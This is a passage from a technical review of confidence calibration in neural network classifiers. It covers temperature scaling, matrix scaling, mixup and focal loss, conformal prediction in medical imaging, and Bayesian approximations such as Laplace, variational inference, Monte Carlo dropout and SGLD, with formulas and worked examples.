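The evidence that architecture affects calibration is weaker. Minderer and colleagues suspected that leaving out convolutions improves calibration, because size and pretraining did not explain why ViT and MLP-Mixer were better calibrated. The medical results of Hekler and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their study also did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence on ImageNet, and it lists architecture, pretraining data, augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and regularisation as candidates. Pretraining on a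 larger version of ImageNet can't be the only cause, since their ViT was pretrained that way too. Separating the other candidates would require retraining large networks many times, changing one factor at a time.

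## How far can a deterministic network be corrected without Bayesian methods?

Developers can correct a network's confidence after training without changing its weights, or they can change the training itself. The simplest correction adjusts confidence with a single fitted number. On data that resemble the examples used for fitting, it removes most of the calibration error and takes almost no computation. A fair comparison with a Bayesian network therefore needs a deterministic network with this correction. Otherwise, researchers may credit averaging over weights with an improvement that the simple correction would also have produced.

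### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes three steps:

1. Hold out labelled examples that the network did not see in training. The validation set that developers already use for tuning will do.
2. Compute the logits $\mathbf{z}_i$ of each held-out example and find the temperature $T$ that minimises the NLL:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}_i/T)_{y_i}$$

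3. In use, divide every logit by $T^*$ before applying softmax.

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. All $K$ probabilities approach $1/K$ as $T$ grows, and the largest approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero. Temperature is the only number to fit, and Guo and colleagues found its best value in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

The two-class network from the previous section is right 95% of the time, but every margin is 9, which gives a confidence of 0.9999. Dividing the logits by $T$ also divides the margins by $T$. The held-out loss is lowest at the margin of 2.94 found earlier, so $T = 9/2.94 \approx 3.06$. This lowers the NLL on new data from 0.45 to 0.20. The network still makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, but its confidence is now 0.95, which matches that error rate.

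Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the correction can't change accuracy. With two classes, the inputs also keep their order of confidence, so a hospital that sends the least confident 10% of cases to a doctor would send the same cases before and after the correction. If the hospital instead accepted every answer with confidence above 0.99, it would accept every answer in the example before the correction and none after it.

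On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%, and its NLL from 1.50 to 1.04. On ImageNet, the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet fell from 5.48% to 1.86%. The method lowered ECE in 18 of their 19 combinations of network and data set, and the exception was a classifier of news articles whose ECE was already below 1%. In every test, the held-out and test examples came from the same distribution, which is the most favourable condition for such a correction.

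### More flexible corrections

Fitting more than one number might improve calibration further. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full $K \times K$ matrix and adds an offset for each class, so the corrected logit of "cat" can depend on the logit of "dog".

Two older methods work on the probabilities directly. Histogram binning sorts the held-out probabilities for a class into bins and replaces each with the class's observed frequency in that bin. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but it chooses the steps from the data and never decreases the corrected probability as the original rises. Guo and colleagues compared all of these methods on the same networks.

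| Correction | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Test error, CIFAR-100 | ECE, ImageNet | Test error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 5.48% | 22.31% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.86% | 22.31% |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 2.23% | 22.56% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | did not converge | did not converge |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 4.36% | 48.10% |
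| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 4.77% | 22.94% |

Matrix scaling worsened the CIFAR-100 network's calibration and added 11 percentage points to its error rate. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, which were fitted on 5,000 held-out images. It therefore overfitted the held-out set, much as the network had overfitted its training set. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, which made it almost identical to temperature scaling. This is further evidence that the logits were mainly too large overall.

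Later work has repaired matrix scaling. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, first showed why one temperature can be too simple. Suppose that the inputs of two classes follow normal distributions with different spreads, and that a logistic regression gives class 1 the probability $s$. With $\ell = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$, the exact correction is

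$$P(Y=1 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\ell^2 + b\ell + c)}}.$$

Temperature scaling can adjust only $b$. For many classes, a full quadratic correction would need far too many parameters, so the researchers kept the matrix and restrained it. Their method applies temperature scaling first and then computes

$$\text{softmax}\big((I + \text{diag}(v) + M)\,\mathbf{z} + b\big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $v$ adjusts each class separately, $M$ holds the effects of classes on one another and $b$ holds the offsets. The fitting procedure penalises the size of $v$, $M$ and $b$. The penalties grow with the number of classes and shrink as held-out data accumulate. With little data, all three stay close to zero and the result is close to plain temperature scaling.

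*CalArena* (2026), by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, is the largest test of such methods so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data. It ranks corrections by how much they improve the Brier score, because a correction can lower ECE while destroying useful information. The table gives average changes over 20 multiclass image experiments, excluding ImageNet.

| Correction | Fall in ECE (points) | Fall in Brier score (× 100) | Change in accuracy (points) |
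|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 8.87 | 5.17 | +0.83 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.58 | 4.09 | 0 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.28 | 4.16 | +0.16 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | 6.69 | −5.10 | −10.92 |
| Plain matrix scaling | −4.21 | −10.12 | −4.39 |

Temperature scaling achieved nearly all of the available reduction in ECE. Structured matrix scaling improved the Brier score about a quarter more than temperature scaling did, because that score covers the probabilities of all classes and the method can also correct some wrong predictions. The method is too slow for ImageNet, where the matrix would have about a million entries. ECE can also be badly misleading. On ImageNet, histogram binning with equal counts lowered ECE by 2.84 points, almost as much as temperature scaling, but accuracy fell by 74 points.

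Tabular models needed much less correction. For standard models on two-class problems, temperature scaling lowered ECE by only 0.67 points. For the strongest recent tabular models on multiclass problems, it lowered ECE by 0.08 points and made the Brier score very slightly worse. The image networks included many older convolutional designs, which probably explains part of their larger gain.

### What one temperature can't correct

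Temperature scaling fits one temperature to the held-out data and applies it to every input. If a skin-lesion classifier gives a photograph of a shoe a margin of 9, its confidence with $T = 3.06$ is 0.95, the same as for a familiar lesion with that margin. Temperature scaling cannot single out strange inputs that receive large logits. Distance-aware networks, which a later section covers, try to lower confidence far from the training data. On corrupted images, a temperature fitted to ordinary photographs can make calibration worse, as Hekler and colleagues found for EVA.

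A single temperature can also give the wrong confidence on familiar data. Suppose half of the inputs are clear cases that the network always gets right, and the other half are true toss-ups between two classes. If every margin is 9, any temperature gives both halves the same confidence. The best temperature sets it to 0.75. The ECE is then zero, since 75% of all answers are right, but the confidence is too low for every clear case and too high for every toss-up.

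Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved a general version of this. Their networks fit every training label with a large margin, and their logits change little close to a training point. Where two classes overlap, such a network is confident in whichever label a nearby training example happened to have, although the true probabilities are one half each. A high temperature spreads the probability over all $k$ classes instead of the two plausible ones. For classes that overlap in pairs, the remaining error is at least of order

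$$\Big(\text{overlap} - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\log k,$$

where the overlap is the shared fraction of each class's range and the error is the average extra NLL compared with the true probabilities. With many classes, this is of the same order as the error from guessing uniformly. The result holds even if someone chooses $T$ with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

The theorem's standard is stricter than calibration, because the probabilities must be right on each input. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the low ECEs that temperature scaling achieves in practice. It matters most where many cases are ambiguous and a user needs to know which ones.

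Temperature scaling also lowers well-founded high confidence along with the rest, according to Kumar and colleagues, who proposed the pairwise training penalty described earlier. On CIFAR-10, their method made 72% of its predictions at a confidence of about 99.7%, while an ordinary network after temperature scaling made only 40% at 99.6%. A clinic that accepts only near-certain answers without review would therefore have to review more of the temperature-scaled network's predictions.

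### Corrections during training

Training-time methods are meant to keep the logits from growing too large. Label smoothing, described earlier, does this by making the training loss lowest at a finite margin. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) describes a variant, margin-based label smoothing, that restrains only those logit differences that exceed a chosen size.

Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples. For inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ and a randomly drawn share $\lambda$, the blended input is $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$ and the loss is

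$$-\lambda \log p_{y_i} - (1-\lambda)\log p_{y_j}.$$

When mixup blends 70% cat with 30% dog, the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, which is a margin of only 0.85 between the two logits. The logits therefore have to shrink between training examples, where ordinary training does not constrain them. Chidambaram and Ge proved that a version of mixup can avoid the failure of temperature scaling on overlapping classes, but this version blends one more example than the input has dimensions, which is impractical for images. In their experiments on image data sets with added label noise, mixup gave clearly better calibration than ordinary training.

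Strong blending may make a network underconfident when it is later used on clean inputs, because training with few clean examples does little to encourage large margins on them. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) lists this sensitivity to the amount of blending as a known weakness.

Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class:

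$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the factor is only 0.0025 at $p = 0.95$, so examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence have almost no influence, and their margins grow much more slowly. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, compares two networks on a two-class task. The network trained with focal loss ($\gamma = 5$) was better calibrated than the ordinary one, with an accuracy of 83.4% against 83.8%.

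However, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has a true probability of 0.9, the expected loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at a forecast of about 0.69. A network that learned to minimise this loss on unlimited ambiguous data would be badly underconfident. With finite data, overfitting raises confidence, so calibration depends on how nearly the two effects cancel. That balance may differ between data sets, so a value of $\gamma$ that worked on one task may not work on another.

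The penalty that Kumar and colleagues proposed targets calibration error itself. Let $r_i$ be the confidence on example $i$ and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a batch of $m$ examples, the training loss is the NLL plus a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j)},$$

where $k$ is larger for predictions with similar confidence. If the network is overconfident at some level, the differences $c - r$ there are negative on average, their products add up and the penalty rises. Training then lowers the logits at that level and can leave the others alone, which is how the method kept so many high-confidence predictions on CIFAR-10. It added no more than 10% to training time but, as noted earlier, can't help once the network makes no training errors.

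None of these methods replaces correction after training. If label smoothing or mixup leaves a network underconfident, it still needs a temperature below 1, and some training-time methods make the later correction less effective. The studies by Minderer, Roschewitz and their colleagues described earlier found no consistent advantage for such methods after correction. Some recent papers on training losses, such as *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025), therefore report their results after temperature scaling. The same standard makes sense for Bayesian networks. On present evidence, the baseline they need to outperform is ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. Structured matrix scaling is a stronger option where the number of classes allows it.

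### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up on a single probability. It returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. In the common "split" version, the procedure is as follows, with a miss rate of $\alpha = 0.2$ and nine held-out examples:

1. Score each held-out example as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.
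2. Take the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Here that is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is 0.65.
3. For a new input, include every class whose score would be at most 0.65, meaning every class with a probability of at least 0.35.

If the network gives a new image probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.38 for dog and 0.12 for toad, the set is {cat, dog}. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set is {cat}. With 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the set is empty, which other versions of this simple score avoid.

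The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for input $X$. It requires the held-out examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions among the ten scores, and the set misses the true class only if it comes ninth or tenth. The argument makes no assumption about the network, which may be as overconfident as it likes. A poor network pays for this with large sets, and Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, notes that these can be too large to be informative.

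The probability is an average over both new inputs and possible held-out samples. With nine held-out examples, the long-run coverage of a given threshold averages 80%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 1,000, the standard deviation is just over one point. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) therefore warns that coverage in deployment can fall below the nominal level, and that the average guarantee does not ensure coverage within subgroups.

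*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows the subgroup problem in practice. The study applied conformal prediction to photographs of seven skin conditions, with 500 held-out images. Overall coverage met its target, but the sets covered ordinary moles too often and every other condition, including melanoma, too rarely, which is the reverse of what a clinic would want. The paper also describes a hypothetical patient population that is 95% white and 5% Black. Sets that cover 92% of the white patients and 62% of the Black patients still satisfy a 90% guarantee. Holding out separate data for each group would solve this, but rare diseases seldom provide enough cases.

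When there are only two classes, the sets carry little information. A network can reach 90% coverage by naming both classes for 90% of patients and a single wrong class for the rest. Nor does the guarantee apply to the single-class sets on their own, although those are the answers a clinic would most like to accept without review. For that purpose, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification, which looks for a confidence threshold $\lambda$ such that

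$$P\big(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

and can guarantee this with a chosen probability over the draw of the held-out data. It may need many examples. On tissue slides for cancer detection, 10,000 held-out images supported higher guaranteed accuracies than 1,000 did.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so coverage can fall far below its target. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 classifiers on two newer collections of similar photographs. Prediction sets designed for 80% coverage contained the true class only 66% and 64% of the time. The paper's proposed method raised coverage to 92% and 88%, but its sets were more than twice as large.

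Results on tabular data from the COVID-19 pandemic were far more uneven. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the target coverage was 90%, and actual coverage ranged across tasks from 84% to almost 100% on validation data and from 12% to 100% at test time. Two standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, so they couldn't show in which tasks coverage would fail.

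Labels from the new setting restore the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue slides from three clinics, and coverage fell below its target at two others. Coverage returned to the target after they recomputed the threshold with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics. A hospital would have to repeat this for each new site and whenever its scanners or mix of patients changed.

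## How does a Bayesian neural network arrive at its confidence?

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of weight settings that fit the training data. This lowers its confidence most on inputs where those settings disagree, whereas temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input. The network's confidence therefore depends on which settings count as fitting the data, how much each contributes to the average and, in practice, how the developer approximates the posterior.

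### From Bayes' rule to an averaged prediction

The calculation starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights that the developer chooses before seeing any data. A common choice is a normal distribution with mean zero for every weight. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

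The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to all the training labels together. Its negative logarithm is the training NLL, summed over the examples instead of averaged. If the prior is normal with variance $s^2$, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant},$$

which is the loss of ordinary training with weight decay. Ordinary training therefore searches for the posterior's mode, the setting with the highest posterior density. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, accordingly describe it as approximate Bayesian inference with the whole posterior squeezed onto one point.

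Small differences in average training loss produce enormous differences in posterior density. Suppose two weight settings have the same prior density and average training NLLs of 0.049 and 0.050. Over 50,000 examples the totals differ by 50, so the first setting has $e^{50}$ times the density of the second, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times. The posterior practically rules out settings that fit noticeably worse, but many settings remain because the data leave most of a modern network's weights undetermined. Wilson and Izmailov argue that these include many different explanations of the data that perform about equally well, and that averaging helps most when this is the case.

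In symbols, the Bayesian model average is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p(y \mid x, w_j)$$

The integral runs over millions of dimensions and has no exact solution, so practitioners approximate it with the sum on the right. The settings $w_1, \dots, w_J$ are sometimes drawn from the posterior itself, but nearly always from a more convenient distribution that approximates it.

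### Why averaging lowers confidence

Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces overconfidence only where the networks disagree. Suppose three equally weighted networks give probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.10 that a photograph shows a cat. The average is 0.69, although two of the three probabilities are close to 1. If all three networks give 0.99, the average is also 0.99, even if the photograph does not show a cat.

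The size of the reduction also depends on averaging the networks' probabilities rather than their logits. The three networks' logit margins between "cat" and the alternative are 4.60, 3.89 and −2.20. Converting each margin to a probability and then averaging gives 0.69, whereas averaging the margins before converting would give 0.89.

In 1992 David MacKay, a pioneer of Bayesian neural networks, published an approximation that shows the effect without any sampling. Take a two-class network and suppose that, under the posterior, the margin for some input follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the averaged probability is

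$$E[\sigma(z)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

The formula works because the curve $\sigma(z)$ is almost the same as the cumulative normal curve $\Phi(z\sqrt{\pi/8})$, which has the same slope at zero. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over a normally distributed $z$ gives another such curve, flatter by exactly the factor in the denominator. For a mean margin of 4, the confidence falls as follows:

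| Variance of the margin | Denominator | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single network) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.70 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.65 |

The denominator acts as a temperature that the network computes separately for each input. This is the main theoretical advantage over temperature scaling, but it depends on how accurate the variance estimate is. If an approximation gives an unfamiliar input a variance of only 1, the network's confidence on that input barely changes.

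Averaging can also lower confidence too far. Let $p_{jk}$ be the probability that network $j$ gives to class $k$. Each $p_{jk}$ is at most the largest probability that network $j$ gives to any class, so

$$\max_k \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} p_{jk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} \max_k p_{jk}.$$

The averaged prediction is never more confident than the individual networks are on average, so averaging helps when the networks are overconfident. If they are calibrated and averaging does not lower accuracy, the averaged prediction is either calibrated or underconfident.

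For example, three networks on a two-class task might each always have a confidence of 80%, be right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. All three agree on 52% of inputs, where their average prediction has a confidence of 80% but is right 98.5% of the time. On the other 48%, the vote is two to one, and the average has a confidence of 60% but is right 80% of the time. Overall, the average is right on about 90% of inputs, with a mean confidence of 70%. Networks trained on the same data share many of their errors, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is smaller in practice. An averaged prediction may still need its own temperature, sometimes below 1.

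### What Bayesian theory promises

A Bayesian forecaster is calibrated if the model and the prior are right. Suppose that nature really draws the weights from the prior and then draws the labels from a network with those weights. The model average is then the true probability of each label, given the training data and the new input. Among all cases with confidence $p$, the share of correct predictions is

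$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = E\big[P(\hat Y = Y \mid D, x) \,\big|\, \hat P = p\big] = p,$$

because the inner probability is the confidence itself.

Philip Dawid proved a stronger version in 1982 for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast, as weather forecasters do. If they update by Bayes' rule, they must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. This holds for the whole sequence of forecasts and for any part of it selected using only information available beforehand, such as all forecasts made on Mondays.

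The probability in Dawid's theorem comes from the forecaster's own model, so a forecaster with a badly wrong model is just as certain of being calibrated as one with a perfect model. The proof does not connect the forecasts to real frequencies. The shorter argument has a similar limit even when the prior is right, because it shows calibration only on average over all the worlds the prior allows, not in the particular one where the network is deployed.

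More data can make a Bayesian model overconfident if the model is wrong. Suppose some group of predictions is right 70% of the time, but the model allows only two rates, 50% and 85%, and gives them equal prior probability. Before any data arrive, its forecast is the average of the two, 67.5%, which is nearly correct. Suppose 700 of the next 1,000 predictions are right. The 85% rate fits these outcomes slightly better than the 50% rate, with an average NLL of 0.683 against 0.693. Over 1,000 outcomes, this small difference produces odds of about 28,000 to one in favor of 85%. The forecast therefore rises to 85%, which is 15 percentage points too high.

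A fixed mixture with 57% of the weight on the higher rate would have been calibrated. Bayes' rule does not converge to such a mixture because it is based on the assumption that exactly one of the possibilities is true, so the average reflects only temporary uncertainty about which one. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) acknowledges that when the truth is a combination of hypotheses, the model average may get worse as data accumulate.

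As a defence, Wilson and Izmailov propose using models so flexible that they exclude almost no solutions, together with a prior that favours plausible ones. Large networks arguably meet the first condition. The second is harder to check, since developers usually choose a normal prior for convenience and few people have an opinion about what any single weight should be. The likelihood can also be wrong. It assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data, and distribution shift violates that assumption.

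An unsuitable prior can make a poor approximation look better than the exact posterior. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, trained small networks on a smooth curve with no training points between −1 and 1. Their reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior. It gave a wide band of uncertainty across the gap because the prior allowed much wigglier curves than the true one. Probabilistic backpropagation, a faster approximation, underestimated the posterior's uncertainty and gave a far narrower band. It scored better on test points spread evenly over the whole range, with an average log-likelihood of −0.25 against −0.42, because the posterior's band was wider than it needed to be.

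A method can therefore score well on calibration without approximating the posterior well, and vice versa. For this reason, Huang calls Bayesian learning a "best-effort" method. Unlike conformal prediction, it offers no guarantee, so its reliability has to be established by testing.

### What each approximation costs

The approximations differ in where they search for plausible weights and how much they store. The table compares them with a single deterministic network of $d$ weights. In the table, $J$ is the number of weight settings averaged, often 10 to 100, and $k$ is the number of inputs to the last layer of a two-class network.

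| Method | Training | Numbers stored | Passes through the network per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, diagonal | Ordinary, plus a pass over the data | $2d$ | $J$, or 1 plus derivatives |
| Laplace, last layer only | Ordinary, plus a pass over the data | $d + k^2$ | 1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | Noisier and usually longer | $2d$ | $J$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Ordinary, with dropout | $d$ | $J$ |
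| Stochastic-gradient sampling | Ordinary steps, but more of them | $Jd$ | $J$ |
| Deep ensemble of $M$ networks | $M$ separate trainings | $Md$ | $M$ |

Storage and prediction time matter most for a product that runs on a phone or in a car, while a hospital that classifies a few hundred scans a day may hardly notice a tenfold increase in either.

### Laplace and last-layer methods

The Laplace approximation turns a network that someone has already trained into a Bayesian one. Near the mode $\hat w$, the negative log-posterior looks roughly like a bowl. Its curvature is a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, and a quadratic bowl corresponds exactly to a normal distribution:

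$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat w,\, H^{-1})$$

The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights well there, and large in flat directions.

The full matrix has $d^2$ entries, so storing it for a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, would take roughly 2,500 terabytes. Practitioners therefore keep only the diagonal, or approximate each layer's block by a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the product form needs 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. They also replace $H$ with a related matrix that uses only first derivatives of the network, because training rarely ends exactly at a minimum and the true curvature can be negative in some directions.

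Weights drawn from the resulting distribution often perform badly. The bowl shape holds only close to the mode, and many draws land where the real loss is much higher. A common remedy is to linearise the network, replacing its output with

$$f(x, \hat w) + J(x)(w - \hat w),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The margin then has mean $f(x,\hat w)$ and variance $v = J(x)\,H^{-1}J(x)^\top$, which go straight into MacKay's formula. The network keeps its original predicted classes, and no sampling is necessary.

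Even with a single weight, the Laplace approximation can be inaccurate when data are few. Suppose that weight is the margin itself, the prior is flat, and nine out of ten cases belong to class 1. The exact Bayesian average probability of class 1 is 0.90. The Laplace approximation has its mode at a margin of 2.20 with a variance of 1.11, which gives an average of 0.86. It differs because the real posterior has a long tail towards large margins, which a symmetric normal distribution misses. With 90 cases out of 100, the error almost disappears. In a large network, many directions in weight space resemble the ten-case example because little of the data constrains them.

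A Laplace approximation also describes the posterior only around one mode, so a very different setting of the weights contributes nothing to the average, even if it explains the data equally well.

Last-layer methods apply the same idea to the final layer alone. They treat everything before it as a fixed function that turns the input into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and they compute the variance as

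$$v = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the last layer's weights. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 such features, so with two classes $\Sigma$ has 4.2 million entries, about a sixth of the size of the network. With 1,000 classes a full covariance would be out of reach again, and practitioners fall back on the product form. The calculation is otherwise exact logistic regression apart from the Laplace step, and one pass through the network is enough for a prediction.

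When only the last layer is Bayesian, the network's confidence leaves out all uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers map a shoe and a skin lesion to nearly the same features, the two get nearly the same confidence, no matter how poorly the data determine the weights of those layers.

### Mean-field variational inference and its successors

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. The developer chooses a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior, which amounts to maximising

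$$E_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\Vert\, p(w)\big).$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it keeps $q$ close to the prior. In the mean-field version, $q$ gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of all the others. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out the usual training steps:

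1. For each weight, draw standard normal noise $\varepsilon$ and set $w = \mu + \log(1+e^{\rho})\,\varepsilon$. The logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive.
2. Compute the loss with these weights, adding the divergence from the prior.
3. Adjust $\mu$ and $\rho$ by gradient descent, and repeat with new noise.

Every weight now has two trainable numbers, which doubles the size of the model. The noise also makes the gradients less precise, so training tends to take longer.

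Assuming that the weights are independent makes the approximate posterior too narrow. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, because the divergence penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none much more heavily than it penalises leaving out plausible regions. For an input whose margin is the sum of the two weights, the true variance is 3.8 and the approximate one is 0.38. At a mean margin of 4, the approximation gives a confidence of 0.98 when it should be 0.93. In this example, mean-field inference removes most of the reduction in confidence that Bayesian averaging should provide.

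In a second experiment by Yao and colleagues, the prior suited the data, but only two of the 82 training points lay in the middle of the range. The mean-field method's 95% intervals contained 46% of test outcomes, compared with 86% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Intervals from more elaborate variational families, built to capture dependence between weights, contained 63 to 65%. The networks had a single hidden layer of 50 units, so the percentages are weak evidence about large models. They show that a more flexible family does not necessarily give a better answer, perhaps because it is also harder to optimise.

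Toure and Stephens try to get dependence and a smaller model at once. They write each $m \times n$ weight matrix as a product,

$$W = AB^\top,$$

where $A$ has size $m \times r$, $B$ has size $n \times r$, and $r$ is small. Mean-field inference then applies to $A$ and $B$. Each entry of $A$ affects a whole row of $W$, so weights in that row vary together. For a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ layer with $r = 15$, the number of trainable values falls from 2 million to 60,000.

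In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks and often improved calibration over ordinary mean-field inference, though the ensembles could still have better likelihood on familiar data. The method also introduces a new restriction, because its approximate posterior gives zero probability to every weight matrix of rank above $r$. This restriction matters less when the best weight matrices are close to low rank. The paper proves that the loss increases only slightly when the discarded part of the matrix is small.

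Variational optimisers aim to reduce the time and memory needed to train a Bayesian neural network. IVON, introduced in 2024, replaces Adam, the standard optimiser. At each step it adds noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy point and uses the result to estimate the curvature of the loss for each weight. The weight's variance is the inverse of this curvature, adjusted for the prior. Adam already stores a running scale for every weight, so IVON needs about the same memory and time as Adam.

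The best variational normal distribution is closely related to the Laplace approximation. Laplace measures curvature at a single point after training, while the variational distribution reflects curvature averaged over all the weight values it covers, so a narrow dip in the loss distorts it less. However, IVON still treats the weights as independent, so it can't capture correlations between them.

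### Dropout and noisy training

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, often half of them, to reduce overfitting. Practitioners normally turn it off when making predictions. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network several times on the same input and averaging the probabilities. They showed that this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, can be seen as a form of variational inference in which sampling from $q$ switches units on and off at random. It works on any network trained with dropout, without further training or extra storage.

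Its uncertainty has an odd source. Suppose the margin is the sum of contributions $c_i$ from the units in the last hidden layer. With dropout at rate $r$, and the usual rescaling of the units that stay on, the variance of the margin is

$$v = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

The amount of training data doesn't appear in this formula. If a hundred units each contribute 0.04 to a margin of 4, a dropout rate of one half gives a variance of 0.16 and leaves the confidence at 0.98. If four units contribute 1 each, the same dropout rate gives a variance of 4 and a confidence of 0.93. The two networks may have equally strong evidence for the answer and differ only in how they spread it over their units. More data can change the confidence indirectly, by changing the contributions, but it doesn't systematically shrink the variance as it would in a true posterior. Developers can tune the dropout rate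 on held-out data, which makes the method resemble temperature scaling with a correction that varies between inputs.

Stochastic-gradient sampling has a better theoretical basis. Ordinary training moves the weights downhill until they settle. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise of a particular size to every step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla U(w_t) + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t$$

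Here $U$ is the negative log-posterior, whose gradient is estimated from a small batch of data, $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is standard normal noise. The weights keep moving through the region of low loss and spend time in each part of it in proportion to its posterior probability, provided the steps are tiny and the run is long enough. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights and averages the copies' predictions.

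Real runs meet neither condition. If the true posterior is a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, SGLD with step size $\eta$ produces a variance of $1/(1-\eta/4)$ instead of 1, which is 3% too large at $\eta = 0.1$ and a third too large at $\eta = 1$. Noise from the small batches adds to the error. Smaller steps reduce both problems, but the weights then move so slowly that successive copies are nearly the same network, and a run may never leave the neighbourhood of its first mode. This probably explains why Yao and colleagues found that SGLD drastically underestimated uncertainty, although the step-size error alone would have had the opposite effect. A variant with momentum, stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, came closest to their reference, but its intervals tended to be too wide.

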